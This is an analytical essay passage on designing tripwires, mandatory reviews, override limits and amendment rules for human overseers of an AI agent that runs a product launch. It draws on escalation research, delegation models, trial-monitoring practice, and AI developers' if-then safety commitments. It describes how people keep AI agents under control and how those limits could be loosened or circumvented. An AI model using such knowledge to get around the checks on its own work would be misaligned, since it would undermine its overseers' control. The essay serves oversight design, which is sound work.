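The general goal had almost no effect. It is like an overseer's promise in week 0 to pull out "if the launch isn't working." People who had planned to switch were more willing to leave, but they left just as often when things were improving as when they weren't. People who had planned to think responded to their recent results, which is how an overseer should behave in a review.

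Each cell of the table had only about 23 people, so the figures are rough. Among people whose results were getting worse, the true difference between a plan to think and no plan could be from about 5 to 59 percentage points. The direct test of whether recent results mattered more to people with that plan narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Participants also didn't know that the three strategies were equally good, so nobody gained by changing. Henderson and colleagues measured people's willingness to leave a course of action, but whether they left at the right times remains open.

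Their second experiment added time pressure. At New York University, 48 people imagined commuting by a route they had chosen and being late for work more and often. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to change routes. Half of them had 5.5 seconds to answer. Among people who had planned to switch, the average rating was 6.7 under time pressure and 4.5 without it. Among those who had planned to think, it was 4.1 under time pressure and 4.6 without it, which isn't a significant difference.

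This evidence is weak because each group had only 12 people and the commute was imaginary, but the result is plausible. A person can carry out a plan to switch in seconds, whereas thinking about how things have been going takes time. If the demand tripwire fires on Sunday evening, the overseer has until Friday to hold a proper review. If a late sales report delays the tripwire until Thursday, a plan to "re-examine the launch" may change very little, and the wholesaler should rely more on the default from week 0.

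### Who sets the limit

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence that a project is failing. The three most effective were setting minimum targets in advance, making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker, and judging people by how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out.

FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one later attempt to replicate this work, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. They kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as they could, then tried again with a stronger version. Because they were testing how people are held accountable, their result isn't direct evidence against minimum targets, but it does make the original experiment weaker support for them.

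Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) report a less encouraging result from a setting closer to the wholesaler's in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. They gave senior executives a new product to launch and later told them that it was failing. The executives strongly tended to carry on, and asking them at launch to choose their own stopping rule did little to reduce that tendency. An informed rule from an outside source worked better. The researchers suggest that managers find it difficult to work out an accurate stopping rule for a complicated decision.

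This could easily happen in the launch example. Suppose the overseer skips the cost calculation and sets the limit for the four-week average at 750 because that feels clearly bad. If mean demand falls to 850, the launch loses $1,000 a week, but the average has only a 2.3 percent chance of being below 750. The tripwire would also almost never give a false alarm, so an overseer who judged it by its false alarms would think it was excellent.

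This is a good reason to have someone other than the overseer calculate each threshold, though the overseer still has to approve it. The finance manager could calculate it from the cost rule and the records of earlier launches. The agent can do the arithmetic, but it isn't the kind of outside source that helped the executives, because the limit would apply to its own work.

### Limits that stop people too early

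Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, proposed that people set a mental budget for each kind of expense, track their spending, and stop when the budget runs out, even if spending a little more would be worthwhile. The paper presented cases in which people stopped spending too soon, including a laboratory study with real money. Most research on escalation starts from the opposite idea, that people who have already spent money are too willing to spend more.

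Suppose the wholesaler has set aside $20,000 for advertising and has spent all of it by week 4 of a launch that is going well. Another $2,000 would sell 200 more units at a margin of $20 each, bringing in $4,000. A manager who refuses to spend it because "the budget is gone" keeps to the limit set in advance and gives up a net gain of $2,000.

The manager goes wrong because the limit applies to past spending, while the decision depends on future costs and income. The entries in the launch register avoid this because none of them limits total spending. A spending cap is still useful for catching an agent that has ordered too much by mistake. But reaching the cap through normal work isn't by itself a reason to end the launch. The reviewer should look at how much income further spending would bring in.

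Henderson and colleagues' table gives a similar reason for caution. Among people whose results were improving, 57 percent of those with a plan to switch gave up their strategy, compared with 32 percent of those with no plan. If the improvement had been real and the strategies had differed, many of them would have left just as things were getting better. An experiment that counts every exit as a success can't detect this, so the wholesaler needs to know whether a limit makes people stop at the right time, as well as whether it makes them stop more often.

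Heath made the related complaint that earlier experiments claiming to show escalation hadn't told people what further spending would cost and bring in. Without those figures, someone who continues may be making a reasonable guess. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) took this complaint seriously when they designed the experiments in *Stuck in the Past*. The size of the problem that tripwires are meant to solve is therefore less certain than the number of escalation experiments might suggest.

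### What happened when medical researchers had to register

Even without a tripwire, the register might change decisions because it fixes what counts as success. In medicine, Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The treatment had a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 percent), but in only two of the 25 published later (8 percent).

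ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers state their main outcome in advance, opened in 2000. Before that, researchers could more easily choose their main outcome after seeing the results. If registration stopped this, we would expect fewer favorable results.

But other things also changed over those decades. A trial is less likely to find a benefit when it compares a new drug with an existing one instead of a placebo, and a company that helps pay for a trial may influence its conclusions. Kaplan and Irvin recorded the type of comparison and the source of funding, and neither accounted for the drop. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. Nobody assigned some trials to register and others not to, so the comparison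 can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes.

Large trials often fail to find a benefit in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covers 120 very large trials from many areas of medicine, and only 33 of them significantly favored the treatment on the main outcome. Smaller trials of the same treatments also tended to have less favorable results if they appeared after the very large trial rather than before it. Early enthusiasm for a treatment evidently fades as evidence accumulates, and registration may be only one of the reasons.

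A fall from 57 to 8 percent is so large that registration would matter even if it explained only a quarter of the drop. The trials would then be evidence that a written record makes it harder to redefine success afterwards, but they don't show whether someone who accepts that a plan has failed will stop it.

### An overseer who didn't make the plan

The executives in Boulding and colleagues' study had to decide whether to abandon a product they were responsible for launching, and the students in Hamburg had chosen and defended their strategies. The overseer of an agent often approves a plan that the agent wrote, and might find it easier to abandon that plan. If so, tripwires would matter less than these experiments suggest.

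Biyalogorsky and colleagues tested something close to this with 142 people, about two-thirds of them full-time MBA students and the rest midlevel managers. The participants read about a company that could invest $2.5 million to launch an improved truck valve. Ninety-eight made the launch decision themselves and learned that a success would put them on the fast track to senior management. The other 44 only gave anonymous forecasts to a boss, who made the decision. In the story, these 44 then spent two years on a different project before the company called them back to help re-evaluate the valve.

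By then, the valve had won a smaller share of the market than expected because of a production problem that nobody could correct. A revised financial forecast valued the product at less than the company would get by dropping it and selling the equipment. On these figures, the company should have stopped. Boulding and colleagues had earlier given the financial figures for a similar case to 20 academic experts, and all 20 chose to stop. Yet 52 percent of the 130 participants in Biyalogorsky and colleagues' analysis chose to continue.

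The people who had made the original decision were more likely to continue, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how good each person now thought the product was. The main cause was people's initial optimism. When the bad news came, they gave too much weight to their first impression, including those who had only supplied a forecast.

An experiment of this size could miss a moderate effect, so the result doesn't prove that personal responsibility is harmless. The 44 forecasters had also studied the case closely, while some overseers will know much less about the plan they approve. Still, people can apparently stay committed to a failing product they didn't choose, if they once believed in it.

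An overseer who reads the agent's plan and accepts its forecast of 1,000 units a week is in a similar position to those forecasters. Automation bias may make the forecast easier to believe. The analyst in the valve case reported only twice, two years apart, but the agent can supply a new reason for optimism every week, such as its week 4 prediction that a price cut would bring sales back to 1,000.

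On the other hand, an overseer may find it easier to stop an agent's plan, because they can blame the agent instead of admitting a personal mistake. Some overseers also distrust AI systems and would welcome an excuse to stop. None of the experiments in this section involved an AI agent, so they can't show which of these effects is stronger. The launch is also hard to interpret, because its overseer had proposed the product and would have been attached to it whoever wrote the plan.

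If early optimism is the main problem, a second reviewer will help only if they don't already share it. In the launch, the finance manager should therefore estimate demand from the sales figures and payment record before reading the original forecast and the reasons for it. The overseer can't do this because they read the forecast in week 0.

### What a direct test would need

Following one launch closely won't show the wholesaler whether the practice works. Dewar and colleagues admitted that even monitoring a single plan for years could not prove their own method's worth unless a competing plan ran in parallel. Later sales will show whether demand was weak, but not what the same overseer would have done with the same figures and no tripwire.

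A direct test would randomly assign overseers to three groups, all supervising the same agent on the same launches. The first group would see the sales figures every Monday. The second would also get an alert when the average fell below 900, and in the third the agent would stop as well as send the alert. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether Fischbacher and colleagues' result for reminders also applies to overseers. Some of the launches should be going well, so that the researchers can count how often each arrangement leads people to end a good plan. The researchers could also tell half of each group that a colleague wrote the plan, to test whether people abandon a colleague's plan more easily than the agent's.

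Such a test would have to be fairly large. Suppose 50 percent of overseers change a failing plan in time without a tripwire and 70 percent do with one. Researchers would need about 186 failing launches, 93 in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A wholesaler with 20 launches a year, two of them with weak demand, would need 93 years to reach that total.

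Researchers could get the numbers in a few weeks by having each participant play through twelve weeks of a simulated launch in an afternoon. But participants wouldn't have promised results to a real superior or spent a month hoping that sales would pick up, so the simulation might understate how hard it is to stop. Companies could also pool their records. Ninety-three wholesalers of this size would together have enough failing launches within a year, but each would need to choose at random which launches had tripwires.

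## Fixed triggers and the overseer's discretion

When the demand tripwire fires in week 4, the overseer has to hold a review but is free to reach any conclusion. The wholesaler could have fixed more or less than this in advance. The case for fixing whether a review takes place is much stronger than the case for fixing what it concludes.

### From an alert to automatic termination

The possible arrangements range from a message that the overseer can ignore to a rule that ends the launch without asking anyone.

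| Arrangement | What happens when the four-week average is below 900 | Is a review compulsory? | Who decides the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory alert | The overseer gets a message, and the agent keeps working | No | The overseer, if they react at all |
| Mandatory review | The agent stops until the overseer has re-examined the plan | Yes | The overseer |
| Override with written reasons | The same, but the overseer has to explain in writing before continuing unchanged | Yes | The overseer |
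| Override with a second signature | The same, but another person also has to agree before the launch continues unchanged | Yes | Both of them |
| Automatic termination | The wholesaler gives the supplier notice at once | No | Whoever approved the register in week 0 |

Only the middle three are strictly tripwires. The advisory alert is probably too weak for a load-bearing assumption. In the trading experiment, people who got only a reminder when they reached their limit sold losing shares about as rarely as people who traded by hand.

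A needless compulsory review is fairly cheap. It costs the wholesaler up to $22,000, and then the agent carries on. If a healthy launch is ended, the wholesaler loses $16,000 by week 12 and perhaps another $100,000 in later sales, and may not be able to start again.

The overseer also knows least before the review. An overseer who decides on Sunday evening that the alarm is probably false hasn't yet seen the test orders or heard about the competitor's price. If we trust overseers' discretion because they know things the register's author didn't, they should have to learn those things before using it.

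### Why the outcome is harder to fix

Nobody can foresee in week 0 everything that might reduce sales. If the product page had failed to take orders on four days, an average of 850 would have been consistent with healthy demand, and automatic termination would have ended a good launch. The wholesaler could write an exception for page failures, but it would also need one for a postal strike, a misprinted advertisement, and anything else that might reduce sales in those four weeks.

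On the other hand, an overseer who is free to act on new information can also accept excuses for continuing. The overseer of the launch proposed the product and would like the sales manager's story about the public holiday to be true. So may others. Suppose the sales director has promised results to the board and phones the overseer on Wednesday. The call is worth making only if the overseer can still choose to continue. Under automatic termination, the overseer could truthfully reply that there is nothing left to decide.

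Which of these matters more depends on how much the right decision varies between launches and how far the overseer's wishes distort their judgment. Economists have a simple model for comparing the two.

### The delegation model

In the model, a principal lets a better-informed but biased agent make a decision. Here the principal is the wholesaler, and the agent is the overseer, not the AI system.

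Every launch has a right stopping point, the level of weekly sales below which the wholesaler should end it. This level differs between launches because their costs differ. The launch in the example breaks even at 1,000 sales a week if the unit cost is $42, and at 818 if it is $38. In week 0, the wholesaler knows only that the right stopping point averages 900 and has a standard deviation s of 60. By the end of the review, the overseer knows the right stopping point for this launch exactly, but is attached to the launch and acts as if that point were b units lower.

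Let θ be the right stopping point and a the one that somebody actually uses. The model sets the cost of a mistake equal to the square of its size:

cost = (a − θ)².

A rule fixed at the average sets a = 900 every time, so its average loss is the variance of θ, s². An overseer with full discretion sets a = θ − b every time, which gives a loss of b². The fixed rule is therefore better when b is greater than s, and worse when b is smaller. If s is 60, the fixed rule's average loss is 3,600. The loss under discretion is 1,600 if the bias b is 40 and 6,400 if it is 80.

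Squaring the error in the stopping point has some justification. If the stopping point is too low by d units, it does harm only when demand falls between it and the correct point. The chance of that is roughly proportional to d. The average weekly loss when it happens is also proportional to d, because a launch just below break-even loses very little. The expected weekly loss is the product of the two, so it is roughly proportional to d².

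The other assumptions are more doubtful. Real overseers don't know the right stopping point exactly. If their judgment also contains a random error with standard deviation e, the expected loss under discretion is b² + e². With a bias of 40, the fixed rule is better when e exceeds about 45 units, and an error that large is easy to imagine after four weeks of noisy sales.

The model also favors the rule by assuming that the wholesaler has found the right average. A rule that is off by m units has a loss of s² + m². With the limit of 750 from the previous section, m would be 150 and the loss would be 26,100, about four times the loss from discretion with a bias of 80.

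No one knows b either. Experiments on escalation mostly count how many people continue with a failing project, and that count can't be converted into units of sales. The wholesaler could roughly estimate b by giving overseers the records of old launches they had proposed, asking at what level of sales they would have stopped, and comparing their answers with the finance manager's. This test would probably understate the bias, because nobody has a reputation at stake in an old launch.

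### Discretion within limits

The wholesaler can give partial discretion by letting the overseer pick any stopping point above a floor. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace this idea to a 1977 result by the economist Bengt Holmström. He proved that limiting the range of permitted decisions at one end is best if losses are quadratic, the bias is constant, and all values of θ within some interval are equally likely.

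Ball and Gao describe a decision-maker who always wants to go too high, so their limit is a cap. The overseer wants to go too low, which makes it a floor, but the reasoning is the same. The floor should be the best single stopping point for all the launches in which the overseer would like to go below it. If t is the right stopping point of the launch in which the overseer's own choice is exactly at the floor, this means

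t − b = the average of θ over launches with θ below t.

If the right stopping points are spread evenly, a standard deviation of 60 means they range from about 796 to 1,004. The solution is then t = 796 + 2b, and the floor is 796 + b. So an overseer with a bias of 40 should be free to choose any stopping point from 836 up, and one with a bias of 80 any point from 876 up.

| | Bias of 40 units | Bias of 80 units |
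|---|---|---|
| Rule fixed at 900 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Full discretion | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Discretion above the best floor | 1,189 | 3,116 |

The floor beats both alternatives in each case. When the right stopping point is high, the overseer's choice stays above the floor, and the wholesaler loses b², as it would under full discretion. When the right stopping point is low, the overseer ends up at the floor. The floor is right on average for these launches, so the loss comes only from their spread and equals b²/3. With a bias of 80, the overseer ends up at the floor in 77 percent of launches, and the arrangement is already close to a fixed rule. At a bias of about 104, the floor reaches 900, and giving the overseer any discretion is no longer worthwhile.

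Holmström's assumptions are narrow. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) derive more general conditions under which a single range is best, and show that these conditions hold when the two parties' preferences are similar enough. They also assume that the principal can't pay the decision-maker according to the outcome. Ball and Gao mention an exception, that a choice between just two decisions can be better than a range when the bias changes a lot from case to case.

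*Random Cap* (2026) and *Delegation without Priors* (2026) do not assume that anyone knows how the right decision varies. In both papers, the best arrangement sets the limit of the permitted range at random. This protects the principal against a bad guess about that variation, but a wholesaler would have a hard time explaining to its sales director that a randomly drawn limit had ended the launch.

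Ball and Gao add a decision-maker who starts out uninformed and has to spend effort to learn the facts. An overseer has no reason to search for a warehouse fault if termination is automatic whatever the search finds. Ball and Gao find that, if the bias is small, the best arrangement also removes the options around the one the decision-maker would pick without investigating. In a launch, that option is probably "continue unchanged." The wholesaler can't sensibly forbid it, because continuing may be right, but it can require evidence for it.

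A floor can also allow exceptions. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016), the principal can pay for an audit that reveals what the decision-maker knows. If the audit is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. According to *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017), trade agreements already work this way. Governments can set any tariff below an agreed cap, but to exceed it they have to verify that circumstances justify doing so.

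For the launch, the audit could be a second signature from the finance manager. The overseer could continue alone if average sales were only slightly below 900, but at 850 the finance manager would have to check the evidence first. Checking a log of refused orders takes an hour, but nobody can verify the overseer's feeling that customers are warming to the product, so in that case the sales floor should apply.

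### Trial committees and their boundaries

Medicine has decades of experience with this question, because committees that monitor clinical trials have formal limits for stopping a trial early and usually some freedom to ignore them. In a lecture, *Interim Boundaries or Guidelines* (Wittes, 2022), Janet Wittes, a biostatistician who has served on many such committees, calls the limits boundaries but adds that "we use them as guidelines."

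One of her cases is CURE, a trial that added the drug clopidogrel to aspirin for patients with acute heart problems. The limit for stopping early was a benefit of four standard deviations in the first half of the trial and three in the second. When about two-thirds of the expected heart attacks, strokes and deaths had been recorded, the benefit was 3.3 standard deviations, above the limit. The committee recommended continuing anyway. It had seen more bleeding among patients on the drug, including seven bleeds in the brain compared with one in the comparison group, and the trial had only three months left.

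By the end, the benefit had grown to about four standard deviations, and there had been seven bleeds inside the skull against five. The three extra months had removed most of the worry about brain bleeds, which the limit didn't account for because it was based only on benefit. But patients in the comparison group went without a useful drug during those months. The override was also milder than it seems, because the rule required two crossings in a row, at least three months apart, before the committee would consider stopping, and only the second of the two interim results that Wittes shows is past the limit. Wittes was on the committee, so she isn't a neutral judge of its decision.

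By contrast, the committee overseeing the trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, followed its rule. Two studies ran side by side, and both were to stop halfway if each had less than a 20 percent chance of success. Under the rule, these chances were calculated from the pooled data of both studies. They were 0 and 12 percent, and the company announced the end of the studies.

Analyzed separately, one study showed harm and the other showed benefit, and the study showing benefit had a 59 percent chance of success. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later wrote that not declaring the studies futile would have been more appropriate. The drug may still not have worked, since two studies of a useless drug can also give opposite results. But pooling two studies makes sense only if their results are roughly similar, and nobody had the authority to say that these weren't. Wittes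 concludes that rules for stopping a study for futility should never be binding.

She also describes a committee that followed its limit when, in her view, it shouldn't have. A trial of pimavanserin for psychosis in several kinds of dementia stopped early because the drug appeared to work, but an FDA advisory panel later voted nine to three against recommending it for patients with Alzheimer's disease. Committees also use their freedom to stop trials sooner. The committee for N-MOmentum, a trial in a disease whose attacks cause permanent damage, recommended stopping although no boundary required it.

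An advocate of discretion picked these few cases for a lecture, so they can't show how often committees wrongly override their limits. The more important reservation is that the overseer is less independent than a trial committee is meant to be. The FDA's draft guideline *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends that the committee be independent of the company paying for the trial. The committee is often the only group that sees the results while the trial runs. It makes a recommendation, and the company decides. The overseer of the launch proposed the product, sees the figures every Monday and decides alone. Trial practice is therefore a better argument for giving discretion to someone like the finance manager than to the overseer.

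### Departures from registered plans

Preregistered studies have the opposite problem from aducanumab, in that researchers frequently depart from their plans and often don't mention it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined the first articles in the journal *Psychological Science* to earn a preregistration badge. They had to drop 11 of the 38 plans, either because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because the plan left out basic details.

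Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plan completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that the article did not fully disclose. These departures were most common in the statistical analysis and in the criteria for excluding participants.

Claesen and colleagues counted even a typing error in the plan as a departure, and one team reported that it had tested 81 children instead of 80. The psychologists they studied were also among the first to try preregistration, but later results are hardly better. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of 92 published studies of electrical activity in the brain kept fully to their plans. Peter Clayson, who led that analysis, suspects that busy researchers don't bother to report small changes.

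Many departures from a preregistered plan are improvements. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), Daniël Lakens lists five situations that can justify one: an unforeseen event, a mistake in the plan, missing information, an untested assumption that turns out false, and the failure of a background theory that the test relied on. His online textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency* gives the example of researchers who didn't anticipate that some participants might be too drunk to do the task. Excluding those participants makes the test better, provided that the researchers report the exclusion and explain why they made it.

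Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, argues that letting researchers change a preregistered test whenever a sample seems to call for it defeats much of the purpose of preregistration. A test has a known false positive rate only if researchers carry it out as written. If they may change it, nobody can list all the changes they might have made, so the true error rate is unknown.

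The same objection applies to a tripwire that overseers can override. Without overrides, the four-week rule catches a fall to 850 in 84 percent of full windows. If overseers override one correct alarm in five, the wholesaler acts on only 67 percent of these falls. Rubin's researchers have to imagine endless repetitions of a single study, but the wholesaler runs 20 launches a year and can count how often overseers override a correct alarm, as long as it records every override.

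Rubin also argues that registering a procedure can make researchers so attached to it that they ignore good criticism. Fixed procedures, Rubin says, suit industrial quality control, where people know from long experience which conditions matter and what each kind of error costs. By that standard, the wholesaler could set a fixed response to late deliveries after seeing a few hundred of them, but should be slower to set one for weak demand for a new product.

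Psychology has a practical model for reporting routine overrides. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* describes Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton's standard template for reporting changes to a preregistered plan. It is harder to be vague on a form with a box for each item than in a free paragraph, and such a form would have exposed many of the omissions that Claesen and colleagues had to find by reading two documents side by side.

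### A limit that people could see coming

Stock exchanges use automatic stops called circuit breakers. China's took effect on Monday, January 4, 2016. If an index of 300 large companies moved by 5 percent, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved by 7 percent, trading ended for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day. It reached both again on Thursday, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

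A common explanation is the "magnet effect." As prices approach a limit, investors who fear being locked in hurry to sell, which pushes prices to the limit faster. The two limits were also close together, so the 15-minute pause may have worked mainly as a warning that investors would soon be unable to sell. Chinese shares were falling for other reasons that week, and two bad days aren't enough to determine how much of the fall the rule caused.

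The delegation model leaves this out because in the model nobody changes their behavior in response to the limit. The wholesaler's customers don't know about the tripwire, so they won't react to it, but people inside the company know about it. A sales manager who expects the agent to stop on Sunday could ask it on Thursday to order two extra weeks of stock. The permit the monitor issues every Monday should therefore limit how much the agent can order, as well as when.

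The case also counts against making rules too hard to change. If the authorities had been required to give a month's notice before loosening the circuit breaker, it might have closed the market many more times. Someone has to be able to suspend a rule that is doing harm, but it shouldn't be the person whose plan the rule has just stopped.

### Commitments by AI developers

AI companies have made advance commitments about their own models. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls them if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, delaying the model's development or release if necessary. He calls such a capability a tripwire, and one example would be the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic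 had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind.

The wording of the trigger can still allow discretion under these commitments, although they fix the response in advance and so seem to leave less of it than a mandatory review. OpenAI's framework at the time referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with such weapons, and Karnofsky points out that terms like this leave a lot of room for interpretation. An easy test is good enough while models fail it, but once they pass, somebody has to decide what the words mean, probably while an expensive release waits on the decision.

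He proposes describing in advance the hardest test a company could realistically run. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task of the same difficulty. A model that passed might still be safe in practice, but the company would have no harder test to run and should act as if the danger were real. This resembles replacing "competition increases" with a specific price on a competitor's website.

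Karnofsky accepts that the early thresholds are educated guesses and that companies will revise them. He thinks waiting for thorough research could take years, while the models keep improving. That is a fair reason to start with rough limits, but starting this way makes the rules for revising them more important. The frameworks he describes are voluntary, so the company that sets a limit can usually also judge whether a model has crossed it and change the limit afterwards.

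In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pause pledge from its policy. The usual argument for such a change is that a company pausing alone may only hand the lead to less careful competitors. That may be true, but competition was foreseeable when companies began making these pledges, and an advance commitment is supposed to withstand that sort of pressure. A pledge that depends on what competitors do could include that condition from the start.

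A pause isn't evidence that a tripwire worked, because a company can also stop, often sensibly, when its managers are alarmed by something nobody had planned for. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 would count in favor of if-then commitments only where the company had written down the condition beforehand and the condition was then met.

### Rules for overrides and amendments

An overseer who overrides a tripwire ignores one firing and leaves the limit unchanged, whereas amending the tripwire changes the limit from then on. Overseers will be tempted to do one when they need to do the other. For example, an overseer who overrides the same tripwire every month has in effect amended it without telling anyone.

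Anyone responsible for the plan should be able to tighten a limit at any time. The overseer should also be free to stop the agent when no tripwire has fired, as the N-MOmentum committee did with its trial. The danger is that people will tighten limits after every scare and then be afraid to relax them. Raising the demand limit from 900 to 950, for example, would stop 40 percent of healthy launches at least once. A tightened limit can have an end date, after which the old limit returns automatically.

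Loosening a tripwire should require approval from someone who doesn't depend on the launch, and should take effect only after a delay. The delay has to outlast the current measuring period so that people can't loosen a tripwire just as it is about to fire. The plan should also define what counts as loosening, since raising a limit on unit cost loosens the tripwire but raising a minimum for sales tightens it. Deleting an entry, averaging over more weeks or moving the expiry date forward can also make a tripwire less likely to fire, even if the limit stays the same.

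If a faulty limit is doing harm during the delay, the overseer can override it case by case. If it fires too often for that to be sensible, as with the circuit breaker, the finance manager can suspend it, but should replace it with a scheduled review so that someone still checks the assumption.

Every override needs an end date. Suppose the overseer finds on Monday of week 5 that a faulty page caused the low sales, has it repaired and restarts the agent on Tuesday. The override could last until Friday, the last day for giving notice, when the overseer would check the sales since the repair. Three days of sales are too few to judge demand well, but they would show whether the repair worked.

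For an expensive decision, two reviewers should have to approve continuing unchanged. Suppose a reviewer working alone would continue a failing launch 20 percent of the time and end a healthy one 10 percent of the time. If two independent reviewers must both agree to continue, a failing launch continues only 4 percent of the time, but a healthy one ends 19 percent of the time. If 80 percent of alarms are correct, and wrongly continuing loses $80,000 while wrongly ending loses $116,000, adding the second reviewer cuts the expected cost of mistakes from about $15,100 per alarm to about $7,000. The benefit shrinks if both reviewers have read the same optimistic forecast.

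Consecutive overrides should also have a limit. If 80 percent of a tripwire's alarms are correct and the errors are independent, two false alarms in a row should happen only 4 percent of the time. Two dismissals in a row are therefore more likely to result from a poor tripwire or poor judgment than from bad luck. The third firing should go to someone else, who decides on the plan and considers whether the entry needs an amendment. If only 45 percent of the alarms are correct, two false alarms in a row happen 30 percent of the time, and the limit could reasonably be three or four.

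The count of overrides should carry over from one launch to the next. In the wholesaler's log, overseers overrode the delivery tripwire all 14 times it was triggered, and nobody looked into it until the end of the year. With a limit of two overrides, somebody would have examined the entry at the third late delivery, and might have prevented the warehouse from running out of stock in some of the three launches where it did.

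### The rules in the launch

The wholesaler doesn't know how biased the overseer is. Because the overseer proposed the product, the wholesaler assumes the larger figure of 80 units and sets the sales floor at 876 units. At $20 per unit, the margin floor is therefore $17,520.

| Entry | What the overseer can approve alone, with written reasons | What needs a second signature |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Continuing with an average from 876 to 900 | Continuing below 876 (finance manager) |
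| Margin | Continuing with $17,520 to $18,000 a week | Continuing below $17,520 (finance manager) |
| Delivery | Continuing if the remaining stock will last, at most twice in a row | A third override in a row (finance manager) |
| Unit cost | Paying up to $41 | Paying more than $41 (finance manager) |
| Cancellation | Nothing | Any change to the terms (company lawyer) |

The model treats weekly sales as known, but a four-week average has a standard error of 50 units, so averages of 880 and 870 are practically the same evidence. The floor is still useful because it settles who has to agree before the plan starts, rather than leaving that open to argument in week 5.

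At an average of 850, the overseer can't continue the launch alone. If the assumed bias had been 40 units instead of 80, the floor would have been 836, and the overseer could have continued alone by writing a paragraph. It is uncomfortable for this to depend on a guess, so a cautious wholesaler would require the second signature for every demand alarm in its first year, until it has seen how its overseers behave.

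The rules also cover the sales manager's request at the end of week 3 to lower the demand limit to 850. Lowering the limit loosens the tripwire, so the request goes to the finance manager and can't take effect before the next measuring period, which starts in week 5. The tripwire therefore still fires at the end of week 4. If the overseer could grant the request immediately, the tripwire wouldn't fire, because an average of exactly 850 isn't below 850.
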